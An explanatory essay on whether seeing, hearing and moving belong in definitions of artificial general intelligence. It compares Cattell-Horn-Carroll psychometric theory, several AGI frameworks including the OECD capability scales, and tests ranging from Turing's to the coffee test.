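# Whether seeing, hearing and moving belong in a definition of artificial general intelligence

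## What does the question mean, and which human abilities does it concern?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, but people disagree about which tasks count. Almost every definition includes reasoning, memory and knowledge, while only some include seeing, hearing and moving a body. A system that cannot see, hear or move could therefore qualify as AGI under one definition and not under another.

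Suppose two models reason equally well, but one only reads and writes text, while the other can also look at a photograph or listen to a recording. The second can do more, such as describe a street scene or pick out the wrong note in a tune. Whether it is also more general depends on what "general" means. Someone who takes the word to mean "able to do what people do" will say it is. Someone who takes it to mean a capacity for thinking through unfamiliar problems may answer that the two are equally intelligent and the second has better equipment.

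Researchers who start from the same theory of human abilities still disagree about which of those abilities general intelligence requires. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that an AI that fails completely at perception cannot count as general, however high its average score. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) include vision and hearing among their ten domains of ability but leave out touch and motor skill, which they regard as a matter of sensors and actuators (the parts of a machine that produce movement).

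A modality is a form in which information enters or leaves a system, such as text, image, sound or movement. The first model in the example is text-only: its developers trained it on text, and it takes in and produces only text. The second is multimodal, so it takes in or produces images, sound or video as well as text. Embodiment means having a physical or simulated body through which a system senses and acts. A warehouse robot has a physical body, and a program that steers a figure around a physics simulator has a simulated one. A chatbot that can process photographs is multimodal but not embodied.

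Grounding is a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. A child who says "lemon" has probably seen, held and tasted one, while a text-only model has only a great many sentences about lemons. Whether those sentences could be enough to connect the word to the fruit is a separate dispute. A system might also get its grounding from a camera, without having a body.

### What psychologists mean by "general"

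In "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "general" refers to breadth. Psychologists who study human intelligence use "general intelligence" to mean whatever different mental tests have in common. The two meanings are easy to mix up, which causes a good deal of confusion about the role of the senses in AGI.

The psychological meaning goes back to Charles Spearman, who in the early 1900s examined people's scores on a mixture of school-like tests. People who did well on one tended to do well on the others. Later researchers kept finding that scores on any two cognitive tests tend to correlate positively, a pattern they call the positive manifold. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* gives a modern example from PISA, the OECD's international programme of school tests. Scores in mathematics, verbal skills, science and problem solving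 correlate at between .8 and .9, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Factor analysis is a statistical method for condensing a large table of such correlations. It replaces many test scores with a few hypothetical variables, called factors, that reproduce the correlations as closely as possible. With one general factor and one narrower one, the model of a person's score on a test looks like this:

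score = (a × g) + (b × broad ability) + remainder

Here g is the general factor, a and b are the test's "loadings", and the remainder covers random error and anything peculiar to that test. If the factors are uncorrelated and everything is on a standard scale, the square of a loading is the share of the differences between people's scores that the factor accounts for. Two tests that each load .7 on g, and have nothing else in common, will correlate at .7 × .7 = .49. If both test spatial skill and each also loads .5 on a spatial factor, their correlation rises by .5 × .5 = .25, to .74. The theory includes broad abilities because some tests correlate more strongly than g alone would predict.

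According to Kyllonen, g explains 30–70% of the variation between people on any given test. McGrew (2023) found a wider range in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, which analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. The tests' loadings on g ran from .25 to .86, so g explained from about 6% to about 74% of the variation, depending on the test.

None of this establishes that g is a physical thing in the brain. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) separates psychometric g, a number calculated statistically, from theoretical g, the biological mechanism that might produce it. The paper compares psychometric g to an engine's horsepower, which can be measured but is not a part of the engine, because it results from fuel, ignition, cooling and other processes working together. On this view,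 g results from abilities that interact, and it would be a mistake to look for a single component that makes a mind general.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is the most widely used classification of human abilities. It has three levels, with the general factor g at the top. Broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving new problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned from schooling and culture), form the second level. Narrow abilities, such as remembering arbitrary pairs of items, form the third. Papers differ on the number of abilities. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) gives roughly eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (2026) gives 17 broad abilities.

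Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines two models. Raymond Cattell and John Horn built one, and John Carroll built the other after reanalysing 460 datasets collected over most of a century. In 1999 the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a common label, largely for convenience, and McGrew compares the result to an arranged marriage. Horn thought g, the proposed single general ability, was a statistical abstraction and wanted to leave it out of the model. Carroll wanted to include it, though he conceded that it might turn out to be a mathematical artefact. The theory that some AGI researchers use to define general intelligence therefore leaves open whether a single general ability exists.

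Critics also charge, according to Kyllonen, that CHC theory lists too many abilities on too little evidence, and that too much of the evidence comes from one family of commercial tests. McGrew, who co-authored both those tests and the Hendrycks definition of AGI, accepts that the theory and the tests once supported each other circularly, but thinks later work on other test batteries has answered the objection. A rival model, which has fitted some datasets slightly better than CHC, places three major factors beneath g: verbal, perceptual and image rotation. A definition of AGI based on this model would put the mental rotation of images near the top of the hierarchy, much more prominently than CHC does.

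Seven of the CHC broad abilities concern the senses or movement.

| Broad ability | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing (Gv) | Perceiving, remembering, transforming and reasoning about images and spatial layouts | In Carroll's 1993 model |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart, remembering them, and working with speech sounds and music | In Carroll's 1993 model |
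| Olfactory ability (Go) | Recognising and interpreting smells | New or less researched |
| Tactile ability (Gh) | Recognising and interpreting what one touches | New or less researched; unconfirmed |
| Kinesthetic ability (Gk) | Sensing the position and movement of one's own body | New or less researched |
| Psychomotor ability (Gp) | Moving the body with precision, coordination or strength | New or less researched |
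| Psychomotor speed (Gps) | Moving the body quickly and fluently | New or less researched |

These seven do not have equal support. Carroll's model included vision and hearing, but he treated smell, touch, bodily sensation and psychomotor skill as outside the study of cognitive ability, and later researchers added them. McGrew still lists the bottom five rows of the table among the domains that need more structural research. Kaufman (2021) notes in *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* that a recent diagram of the theory marks three broad abilities, including touch, as unconfirmed. An AGI definition that includes only vision and hearing from this list is close to Carroll's own boundary.

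Joel Schneider and McGrew, who have twice updated the taxonomy, also put sensory and motor abilities, such as auditory processing, in a group of their own. Their other groups are domain-free capacities, which a person can apply to any kind of material, and acquired knowledge, such as literacy and numeracy. Working memory is domain-free because it can hold a tune or a telephone number. According to McGrew, Cattell had earlier drawn a similar distinction between general capacities (reasoning, memory, fluency of recall and speed), "provincial powers" belonging to a particular sense or to movement, and skills that people develop through their environment.

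That gives a principled reason for treating the sensory and motor abilities separately, but it doesn't show that they fall outside intelligence, since a separate group of abilities can still be part of it. The boundary is also unclear in at least one place, because psychomotor speed could reasonably be grouped with either speed or movement.

### What the tests ask people to do

The names of these abilities suggest eye charts and hearing tests. The actual items are rather different.

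As an example of visual processing, Kyllonen describes a puzzle by the psychologist J. P. Guilford. A wooden block is painted red all over and cut into a 3 × 3 × 3 stack of smaller blocks. How many of the small blocks have exactly one red side? The answer is six, one in the middle of each face.

A typical auditory processing task is sound blending, in which the test taker hears the separate sounds "k", "a" and "t" and says which word they make. Hendrycks and colleagues include this skill in their hearing domain.

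In a test of psychomotor ability, a person might use a control to keep a marker on a moving target. *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment* (2025) examines a version in which candidates for military selection track an airplane.

Guilford's puzzle needs no picture. A text-only model can read it and might well get it right, either through something like spatial imagery or by counting corners, edges and faces. We couldn't tell which from a correct answer alone. Psychologists classify the puzzle under visual processing because of the operations that people seem to perform on it, and whether it is presented in words or pictures has little to do with the classification. An ability is therefore different from a modality. Connecting a camera to a model gives it a new modality, but doesn't establish whether it can do anything intelligent with the images.

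Visual processing differs from eyesight for the same reason. In a mental-rotation item, the test taker sees two drawings of objects made of cubes and decides whether they show the same object from different angles or two objects that are mirror images. A person with perfect vision can stare at large, clear drawings and still get the answer wrong, because the hard part is working with the image after seeing it. An optician measures acuity, the fineness of detail that an eye can resolve. The test taker needs enough acuity to see the drawings, but having more than that doesn't help.

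The distinction between ability and acuity also applies to hearing, though it is harder to draw there. An audiologist measures acuity by finding the faintest tone that someone can detect. In a test of sound blending, which measures ability, the listener joins up sounds that are comfortably loud. But tests of auditory processing also include telling similar sounds apart, which looks a lot like measuring acuity. Kyllonen calls these abilities more perceptual in nature than the others and doubts that they are as pertinent to testing AI.

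"Visual processing" can mean recognising what is in a picture or manipulating shapes in space, and a model might be good at one and poor at the other. In McGrew's 46-test analysis, the visual factor came mainly from spatial tests such as block rotation. Tests of recognising pictures and identifying incomplete images loaded weakly on a learning factor instead (.23 and .16). The same two tests had helped to define the visual factor in an earlier analysis by Carroll, which included fewer spatial tests. One explanation McGrew suggests is that recognising objects and using sight to guide action rely on different pathways in the brain.

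Ability and equipment are hard to separate in movement. According to *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, a psychomotor test depends on both perception and the muscular response, whereas an ordinary cognitive test requires little more than a spoken word or a tick in a box. If someone loses the airplane, the fault could lie in the eye, the hand or the coordination between them. The CHC definition of psychomotor ability also includes strength, which is clearly equipment. This makes it easier to understand why Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skill, but their decision also excludes coordination, which is plainly more than equipment.

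### Three claims behind the word "required"

The claim that AGI requires seeing, hearing or moving could mean that the ability is part of general intelligence, that a system needs it to acquire general intelligence, or that a system needs it for people to measure or use its intelligence. Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to the others.

Fourati's argument concerns what general intelligence is. If visual processing is a component of it, then the text-only model in the opening example lacks that component, and skill at logic can't make up for it. Psychological data are less direct evidence on this claim than one might expect, because factor analysis works on differences between people. If every adult recognised faces equally well, face recognition would produce no factor, but a machine that couldn't recognise faces would still lack an ability that every adult has. Carroll himself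 thought that uncorrelated scores on two tests probably meant the underlying processes were different, but he was much more cautious about concluding from correlated scores that the processes were the same.

The results also depend on which tests psychologists choose to include. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized "g"*, argues that g looks more important than it is partly because researchers favoured tests of "higher mental processes". He prefers a rough definition that Cattell gave him in conversation: a task is cognitive if it involves reacting to stimuli that vary in difficulty or complexity. By that definition, comparing two musical notes would be a cognitive task if the comparison were hard enough. If Stankov is right, using g to show that the senses are peripheral risks circularity, because an earlier judgement that they were peripheral helped to shape g.

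The causal claim about acquisition is that a system may have to see or handle objects to learn what it needs for general reasoning, even if it could manage without those abilities afterwards. An adult who goes deaf late in life, for example, keeps the language they learned by ear. Researchers can test this claim, at least in principle, by training a model without some modality and looking for what it fails to learn. The text-only model in the opening example reasons as well as its rival, so it evidently didn't need images of its own to learn to reason that well. Someone who thinks the senses are necessary can still reply that people with working eyes and hands wrote most of the text it learned from, so it depends on their experience.

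Many reasoning tests use pictures. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, the test taker works out the rule behind an arrangement of figures and then applies it. Someone who can't see the page will score nothing, but that score doesn't measure their reasoning. Psychologists use the term "construct-irrelevant difficulty" for difficulty that comes from something other than the ability a test is meant to measure. Kyllonen gives sight-impaired people as a case where examiners make accommodations for this reason. A text-only model has the same problem with the matrices, and a sensible first step is to describe the puzzle in words, provided that the description doesn't give away the rule. But if the examiner wants to measure visual processing, a test without the picture would no longer measure it.

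## Where do ability-based definitions of AGI draw the line?

Four frameworks define or measure AGI by listing human abilities. The lists overlap heavily on reasoning and knowledge. They differ clearly on movement, and less obviously on how much a system has to see and hear.

Two of the four frameworks come from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties and proposes comparing AI with people on each. Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition in October 2025, and it follows CHC theory the most closely. The fourth framework is the AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025 by the Organisation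 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The indicators are nine scales meant to help governments judge how AI will affect jobs and schools.

### Reasons for leaving movement out

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The third is that whether a system counts as AGI should depend on cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not on physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They say that being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI.

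"Levels of AGI" leaves physical tasks out of its definition partly because most definitions already focus on non-physical ones. Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, had long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The paper also notes that AI's physical capabilities seem to lag behind its non-physical ones, despite recent advances in robotics. It acknowledges that a system might need a body to acquire the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. If so, embodiment would be critical to some paths toward AGI but still not part of the definition.

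That last point is sound, because it separates how a system acquires intelligence from what intelligence is. The remark about robots lagging is much weaker. AI being bad at something is no reason to think intelligence doesn't include it, and Morris and colleagues don't reason this way about anything else. They judged that the language models of September 2023 had reached only the lowest level, "Emerging", in mathematics, yet they didn't propose dropping mathematics. Perhaps their concern was practical, and they thought that if AGI required good robots, the label might come too late to warn anyone about a system that could already do most office work. That would be a reason to track non-physical abilities separately, but it wouldn't settle what "general" means.

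"Levels of AGI" says that physical skill adds generality, but its ratings don't reflect this. It places systems in a grid with six levels of performance and two columns, "narrow" and "general", and defines the general column as a wide range of non-physical tasks. Being able to cook dinner would therefore not change a model's general rating. Physical skill can count towards a narrow rating, and the paper predicts that fully self-driving vehicles will earn a high one.

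Hendrycks and colleagues have a different reason for excluding motor skill and touch. They want to test what a mind can do rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A pianist who breaks a wrist, for example, plays worse but is no less intelligent. This is a better reason because it would still hold if robots were excellent.

If they applied it consistently, though, it would cast doubt on several abilities their own definition scores. Pointer fluency, worth 1% of the total AGI Score, is the speed and accuracy with which a system moves a mouse. The sample tasks include closing browser tabs one by one and sketching a rough *T. rex*, and the paper links pointer fluency to a CHC ability called movement time. Simple and choice reaction time are worth another 1% each. In one reaction test, the system has to say "hello" immediately after reading the instruction. Its speed depends partly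 on the computer it runs on, which is why Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties and recommend measuring it separately.

The voice items are even harder to reconcile with the stated aim. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3% for the "quality and responsiveness" of a synthesised voice, including whether it sounds natural or robotic. How a person's voice sounds depends a good deal on their throat and mouth. Rhythmic ability, worth 1%, covers both hearing that two rhythms differ and keeping a beat by playing or humming along.

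They could reply that an AI needs no muscles for any of this. It produces a sound file much as it produces text, and they specify that it can use a virtual mouse because they don't assume that an AGI must have a body. The boundary would then lie between what a computer can do by itself and what requires extra machinery. That fits almost every item on the list. It also fits a visual reasoning question borrowed from a Google robotics benchmark, which shows a suitcase and asks the system to choose which of several coloured paths the zipper should follow, but not to pull the zipper.

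But a program needs no more hardware to make a simulated figure walk across a room than to draw circles with a virtual mouse, and Hendrycks and colleagues count only the drawing. So a concern about hardware doesn't justify ignoring coordination, at least where a simulator can test it.

"A Definition of AGI" seems to concede that movement involves some intelligence. The first limitation it lists is that its conception of intelligence isn't exhaustive, and its example is the exclusion of kinesthetic (bodily) abilities, which the psychologist Howard Gardner counts as one of several intelligences. If movement were only a matter of actuators, a definition of intelligence would lose nothing by omitting it. The paper includes physical tasks in a separate category, "Replacement AI", meaning AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. An AI could therefore qualify as AGI by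 matching an educated adult in every domain the paper tests and still be unable to change a tyre.

### Reasons for including it

Burnell and colleagues include motor control. One of their ten faculties is "generation", the ability to produce text, sound, actions and internal thoughts. Actions include controlling a body or robotic actuators, operating a computer and using tools. Moving a virtual mouse and moving a robot arm therefore belong to the same faculty, which avoids the awkward boundary in the Hendrycks definition. Generation covers how well a system carries out an action, while deciding which action to take belongs under reasoning and planning.

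The two frameworks list abilities for different purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues try to assess the mind separately from its physical equipment, while Burnell and colleagues want to know what the whole system can accomplish, by whatever mechanism. Burnell and colleagues also object that earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

This is a change from the laboratory's position in 2023. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg helped write both papers. The later one presents the 2023 levels as a first step, and its main text doesn't discuss the earlier decision to leave out physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a set of abilities that a generally intelligent system should be expected to exhibit. Taken literally, this changes controlling a body from an optional extra to part of one of ten required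 faculties.

In practice, movement may play only a small part. Their appendix lists 13 abilities under visual perception and 11 under auditory perception, but gives motor control a single sentence with no subdivisions. They also think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to artificial systems. Someone who built tests from this taxonomy could therefore give movement very little weight without contradicting it.

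The OECD has a more practical reason for including movement. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* aims to compare AI with the full range of abilities that people use in the job market, and many jobs involve handling things. Three of the OECD's nine scales concern vision or the body. Each runs from level 1, which covers problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, where AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The current ratings, from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, describe the state of the art in November 2024.

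| Scale | Rating | Typical task at that level | Typical task at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 3 | Guiding an autonomous vehicle | Understanding changing scenes in real time, in any conditions a person might meet |
| Manipulation | 2 | Picking up toy blocks and putting them in a container | Helping a person get dressed |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carrying supplies around a hospital | Assisting people with disabilities at home |

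Manipulation means handling objects, including the sensing and planning required. Robotic intelligence means combining perception, movement, language and problem solving to act independently. A robot could have dexterous hands and still score badly on robotic intelligence if it couldn't work out what needed doing.

The evidence behind these ratings is uneven. For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, three reached level 4, and none reached level 5. For manipulation, they found 11 benchmark tasks but nothing that covered levels 4 and 5 comprehensively. The robotic intelligence rating is based on a literature review, workshops and interviews.

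The ratings are also two years old. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, but its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presents a new measure based on the existing indicators and lists no revised ratings. The associated 2026 working paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares AI's abilities with the requirements of different occupations. Some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. Separate scales are useful for that comparison, whether or not physical abilities belong in a definition of general intelligence.

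The 2024 ratings don't support treating AI's physical abilities as uniquely far behind. Manipulation and robotic intelligence were at level 2, but so were problem solving, social interaction and metacognition. This is weak evidence, because a 2 on one scale needn't mean the same as a 2 on another. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

### What counts as seeing and hearing

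Hendrycks and colleagues are the most specific about perception. They give visual and auditory processing 10% of the AGI Score each, the same as mathematics or general knowledge, and divide the points as follows.

| Domain | Sub-ability | Weight | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Perception | 4% | Recognise and describe images and short videos, and notice anything odd or missing |
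| Visual | Generation | 3% | Produce simple images, complicated images and short videos |
| Visual | Reasoning | 2% | Rotate and fold shapes mentally, complete partial figures, read charts |
| Visual | Spatial scanning | 1% | Trace mazes, count people in a picture, find a hidden figure |
| Auditory | Speech recognition | 4% | Transcribe clear and noisy speech as accurately as a person |
| Auditory | Voice | 3% | Speak naturally and converse without long delays or interruptions |
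| Auditory | Phonetic coding | 1% | Distinguish, blend and separate speech sounds |
| Auditory | Rhythmic ability | 1% | Recognise, reproduce and keep a beat |
| Auditory | Musical judgement | 1% | Tell which note is higher or which chord clashes |

A system gets none of the 2% for visual reasoning unless it is proficient at every task in the group, which means scoring above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clocks. For perception, it gets 2% if it is proficient at one kind of task and the full 4% only if it is proficient at all five.

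The weights don't follow the psychology very closely. Hendrycks and colleagues give recognition and description twice as much weight as visual reasoning, although spatial tests did most to define McGrew's visual factor. This weighting doesn't come from CHC theory, though it may be a reasonable judgement about what is useful in a machine.

Image generation fits even less well with a definition based on matching a well-educated adult. Very few educated adults could produce a realistic video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI generates pictures by direct computation, whereas people often need tools to put a complicated mental image on paper. They still include image generation because they consider turning abstract concepts into new images a critical part of general intelligence "in the modern era". But people were generally intelligent before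 they had video cameras, so this requirement seems to be based more on what current AI products can do than on the human mind.

Tests outside the visual and auditory domains also require sight and hearing. Text accounts for only 2 of the 10 percentage points given to working memory. The rest require a system to hold sounds or images in mind, or to match items across modalities, such as remembering which picture went with which word. The long-term memory tests include recalling a film and redrawing a diagram two days later, and the retrieval tests include naming objects in a slideshow. Someone who thought perception irrelevant to AGI would therefore have to do more than delete the visual and auditory domains from the definition.

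Burnell and colleagues put all perception into one faculty, which ranges from detecting brightness, contrast, loudness and pitch to recognising objects and following speech. They call the simpler abilities "low-level" because these involve little interpretation of meaning, but admit that the dividing line is fuzzy. Detecting loudness is close to plain acuity, so this part of the framework measures something very like the quality of a sensor, which Hendrycks and colleagues set out to avoid measuring.

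Burnell and colleagues are more original in their treatment of text, which they count as a modality in its own right, with no direct human equivalent. On this view, a text-only model does perceive. People take in written words through another sense, usually sight, or touch if they read braille. A language model receives text directly, as short pieces called tokens that software has converted into numbers. Burnell and colleagues regard this as an easier version of reading, because the model doesn't have to pick out letters on a page, though the conversion loses information and may contribute to models' trouble with spelling. Their minimum standard is that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees the same text.

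The detailed taxonomy leaves out touch, smell and the sense of temperature for now. The stated reason is that their importance for intelligent behaviour remains unclear, even though all three could help a system that cooks or works in a factory. Leaving out touch fits poorly with including motor control, because handling objects depends heavily on touch. Buttoning a shirt is hard with numb fingers, and the OECD counts touch among the senses that provide feedback for manipulation.

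The OECD has no scale for hearing. Speech falls under the language scale, which has six dimensions, including the modalities a system can handle. Recognising a melody or the sound of breaking glass has no obvious place on any of the nine scales.

Morris and colleagues say very little about sight or hearing. They exclude physical tasks, which removes the need for a robot, but looking at a photograph isn't obviously a physical task. Their suggestions for a future benchmark include spatial reasoning and language but don't mention either sense. They did classify Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta, as "Emerging AGI", so they evidently didn't think a system had to see or hear to count as general, at least at the Emerging level.

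### How would they rate a system that cannot see?

Imagine a model that matches or beats educated adults at everything it can do in text, but cannot take in images or sound.

The Hendrycks definition gives the clearest result for this model, which fails because only a score of 100% signifies AGI. A blind professor would also score below 100%, since the scoring makes no exception for people who can't see the visual items. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested dimension, which is much more demanding than being well educated. They also recommend publishing a system's cognitive profile (its score on each ability), because a high total can hide a complete failure in one area.

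Under the 2023 levels, whether a text-only model could be an AGI depends on which of two statements one applies. Morris and colleagues say that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately, and describing a photograph seems to be such a task. But they also expect that a system would only have to pass a very high percentage of tasks, probably short of 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite gaps in their abilities. Whether the model passes would then depend on how many of the tasks involved pictures or sound, and they leave both the tasks and the percentage for later work.

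Burnell and colleagues write in a footnote to their 2026 framework that a system "may not need to perceive **all** modalities to behave intelligently", though each additional one will probably help. But they also say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties, which include perception, clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. To decide whether a system lags, they would give it the same tasks as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate the percentage of them it outperforms. A score below the median on any faculty counts as a significant cognitive weakness.

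Whether a model beats the median adult on perception depends on how an evaluator combines the modalities into one score. Suppose vision, hearing and text have equal weight, and the median adult averages 80 out of 100. A model with perfect text comprehension and no sight or hearing would average (100 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 33. With perfect hearing as well, it would average about 67, still below the median. But if the evaluator left out vision and hearing because they didn't apply to a text-only model, that model would average 100 and beat nearly everyone.

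Burnell and colleagues don't choose between these methods. They mention simple aggregation and item-response theory, a statistical technique that estimates ability from a test taker's answers to questions of varying difficulty. Item-response theory wouldn't settle the matter, because someone would still have to decide whether a question with a picture the model cannot receive counts as answered wrongly or as not asked. The footnote supports treating it as not asked, while the aim of matching the full breadth of human cognition supports counting it as wrong. The same problem arises with motor control for a chatbot with no body.

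Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate whole systems, including any built-in tools, so a text-only model with a separate image-recognition program attached would count as able to see. They accept the drawback that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on which tools its developers have connected to it.

The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Neither a text-only model nor any other system without a body would meet it. But the same chapter describes AGI as AI that matches the full range of human "cognitive and social abilities", with no mention of physical ones. Dropping the manipulation and robotic intelligence scales wouldn't reconcile the two statements, because the social interaction scale also covers embodiment. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2 on that scale, partly because it has no body.

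Another problem with the benchmark is that the OECD rates the best AI of any kind on each scale, so the vision rating can come from one system and the manipulation rating from a factory arm. In principle, nine specialised machines could bring all nine scales to level 5 without any one of them being general. To use the scales as a test of AGI, the OECD would have to require a single system to reach level 5 on every scale.

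| | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeing** | Not specified | One of ten domains, plus items in others | Part of the perception faculty | Own scale |
| **Hearing** | Not specified | One of ten domains, plus items in others | Part of the perception faculty | Speech only, within language |
| **Touch** | Not specified | Excluded | Set aside for now | Feedback for manipulation |
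| **Smell** | Not specified | Not included | Set aside for now | Not included |
| **Moving a body** | Adds generality but not required | Excluded | Part of the generation faculty | Two scales, plus part of social interaction |
| **Moving a pointer** | Not specified | 1% of the score | Part of the generation faculty | No separate scale |
| **Speed** | Not specified | One of ten domains | Measured separately | Time limits in manipulation tasks |
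| **Main reason for the boundary** | Most definitions are non-physical, and robots lag | To measure the mind and not its equipment | To cover the breadth of human cognition | To cover abilities used in jobs |
| **Standard for full generality** | A very high share of non-physical tasks | 100% | No faculty behind people's | Level 5 on every scale, as a possible benchmark |
| **Could a text-only system meet it?** | Possibly | No | Depends on the scoring | No |

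## Which tests, forecasts and claims of AGI require senses or a body?

Some definitions of AGI name tasks instead of abilities, such as holding a conversation, cooking a meal or doing most of the jobs that people do. Such a definition can require sight or movement without mentioning either, since a cook has to find the pan and lift it. It can also leave unclear whether a machine needs either, because the machine may be able to do with text what people do with their eyes and hands.

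### Turing's typed questions and Harnad's objection

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that within about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

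In Turing's test, the contestants type their answers, ideally on a teleprinter, so the interrogator can't see, touch or hear them. Turing counted this as an advantage because it draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He thought it unfair to mark a machine down for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Contestants may boast about their strength, but the interrogator can't ask them to prove it.

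Turing's test still involves the senses indirectly, because the interrogator can ask about them. Turing's first sample question is about the length of a contestant's hair, and an interrogator could also ask how a wet dog smells. A machine that had never smelled anything would have to answer from what it had read. Turing seems to have noticed this problem with sight. He guessed that most of the brain's storage is used for visual impressions, and that a machine could play the game with about a billion binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man". Presumably he thought a sighted opponent would have more to say about how things look.

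Turing also suggested that a machine could become intelligent if people built a simple "child" machine and educated it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but this didn't worry him. He gave the example of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Her education showed, he thought, that teaching only requires teacher and pupil to have some way of communicating with each other.

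Keller managed without sight and hearing, but she could still touch, smell and move about, and her teacher spelled words into her hand. Her case therefore doesn't show that a mind can manage without any senses, and Turing didn't claim that it did. At the end of the paper he describes two ways to begin. Researchers could teach a machine something abstract, such as chess, or they could buy it the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought researchers should try both. His test doesn't require a body, but he allowed that one might be useful in training.

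The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that typed conversation was too small a sample of what people do. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he described a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must hold a conversation and also deal with objects and people as competently as a person does. It would have to recognise a friend across the street, pass the salt at dinner, and talk about both.

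Harnad had two reasons. We can't observe another person's mind directly, so we infer it from behaviour, and he saw no principled basis for considering only verbal behaviour. He also suspected that verbal behaviour depends on the rest, because words need grounding in things the speaker can recognise and handle.

The first reason is weaker than it seems, because people readily accept that a pen friend has a mind, or someone whom illness has left almost completely paralysed. Passing Harnad's test would be stronger evidence of a mind than passing Turing's, but failing it would be very weak evidence that a system lacks one.

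The second reason amounts to a prediction that a machine that can't sense and act can't keep up a typed conversation indefinitely. If that is right, adding a robot to the test doesn't change which machines pass, since only a machine capable of using a robot body could pass Turing's version. If it is wrong, Harnad's test excludes machines that converse as well as anyone, and only his first reason could justify that.

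### Coffee, cooking and paid work

Early predictions about AI mixed physical and mental tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a 1970 prediction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and have a fight. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a computer that could do any task a person could, including fixing a car, and most of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels of AGI for much the same reason, which is a weak argument in both cases.

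Several proposed tests keep the physical tasks, though not all of them insist on a robot.

| Test | Usual source | What the machine has to do | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee | Yes |
| Kitchen test | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, 2022 | Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Yes, but it is one of five tasks, and three are enough |
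| Robot student test | Ben Goertzel, AGI researcher | Enrol at a university, take the same classes as people and earn a degree | On a campus, yes; for an online degree, no |
| Employment test | Nils Nilsson, computer scientist, 2005 | Do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay | For many of the jobs |
| Tong test | Peng and colleagues, mainly in Beijing, 2023 | Carry out an unlimited variety of physical and social tasks in a simulated world | A simulated one |

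The coffee test is hard because it takes place in a stranger's home. A café coffee machine makes better coffee than most people do, and nobody would call it AGI. In an unfamiliar house, the robot has to find the kitchen, guess which cupboard holds the filters and work out how to use a coffee maker it has never seen. Most of that is perception and common sense. But the robot also has to pour the water without spilling it, and it fails if it drops the jug, even if it did everything else correctly.

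This makes a failure hard to interpret, just as a pianist with a broken wrist may play wrong notes despite knowing the piece. A tester could avoid the problem by having the AI watch through a camera worn by a person who does exactly what it tells them and nothing more. An AI that got coffee made this way would have shown nearly all the intelligence the test was meant to detect, except whatever intelligence the movement itself requires.

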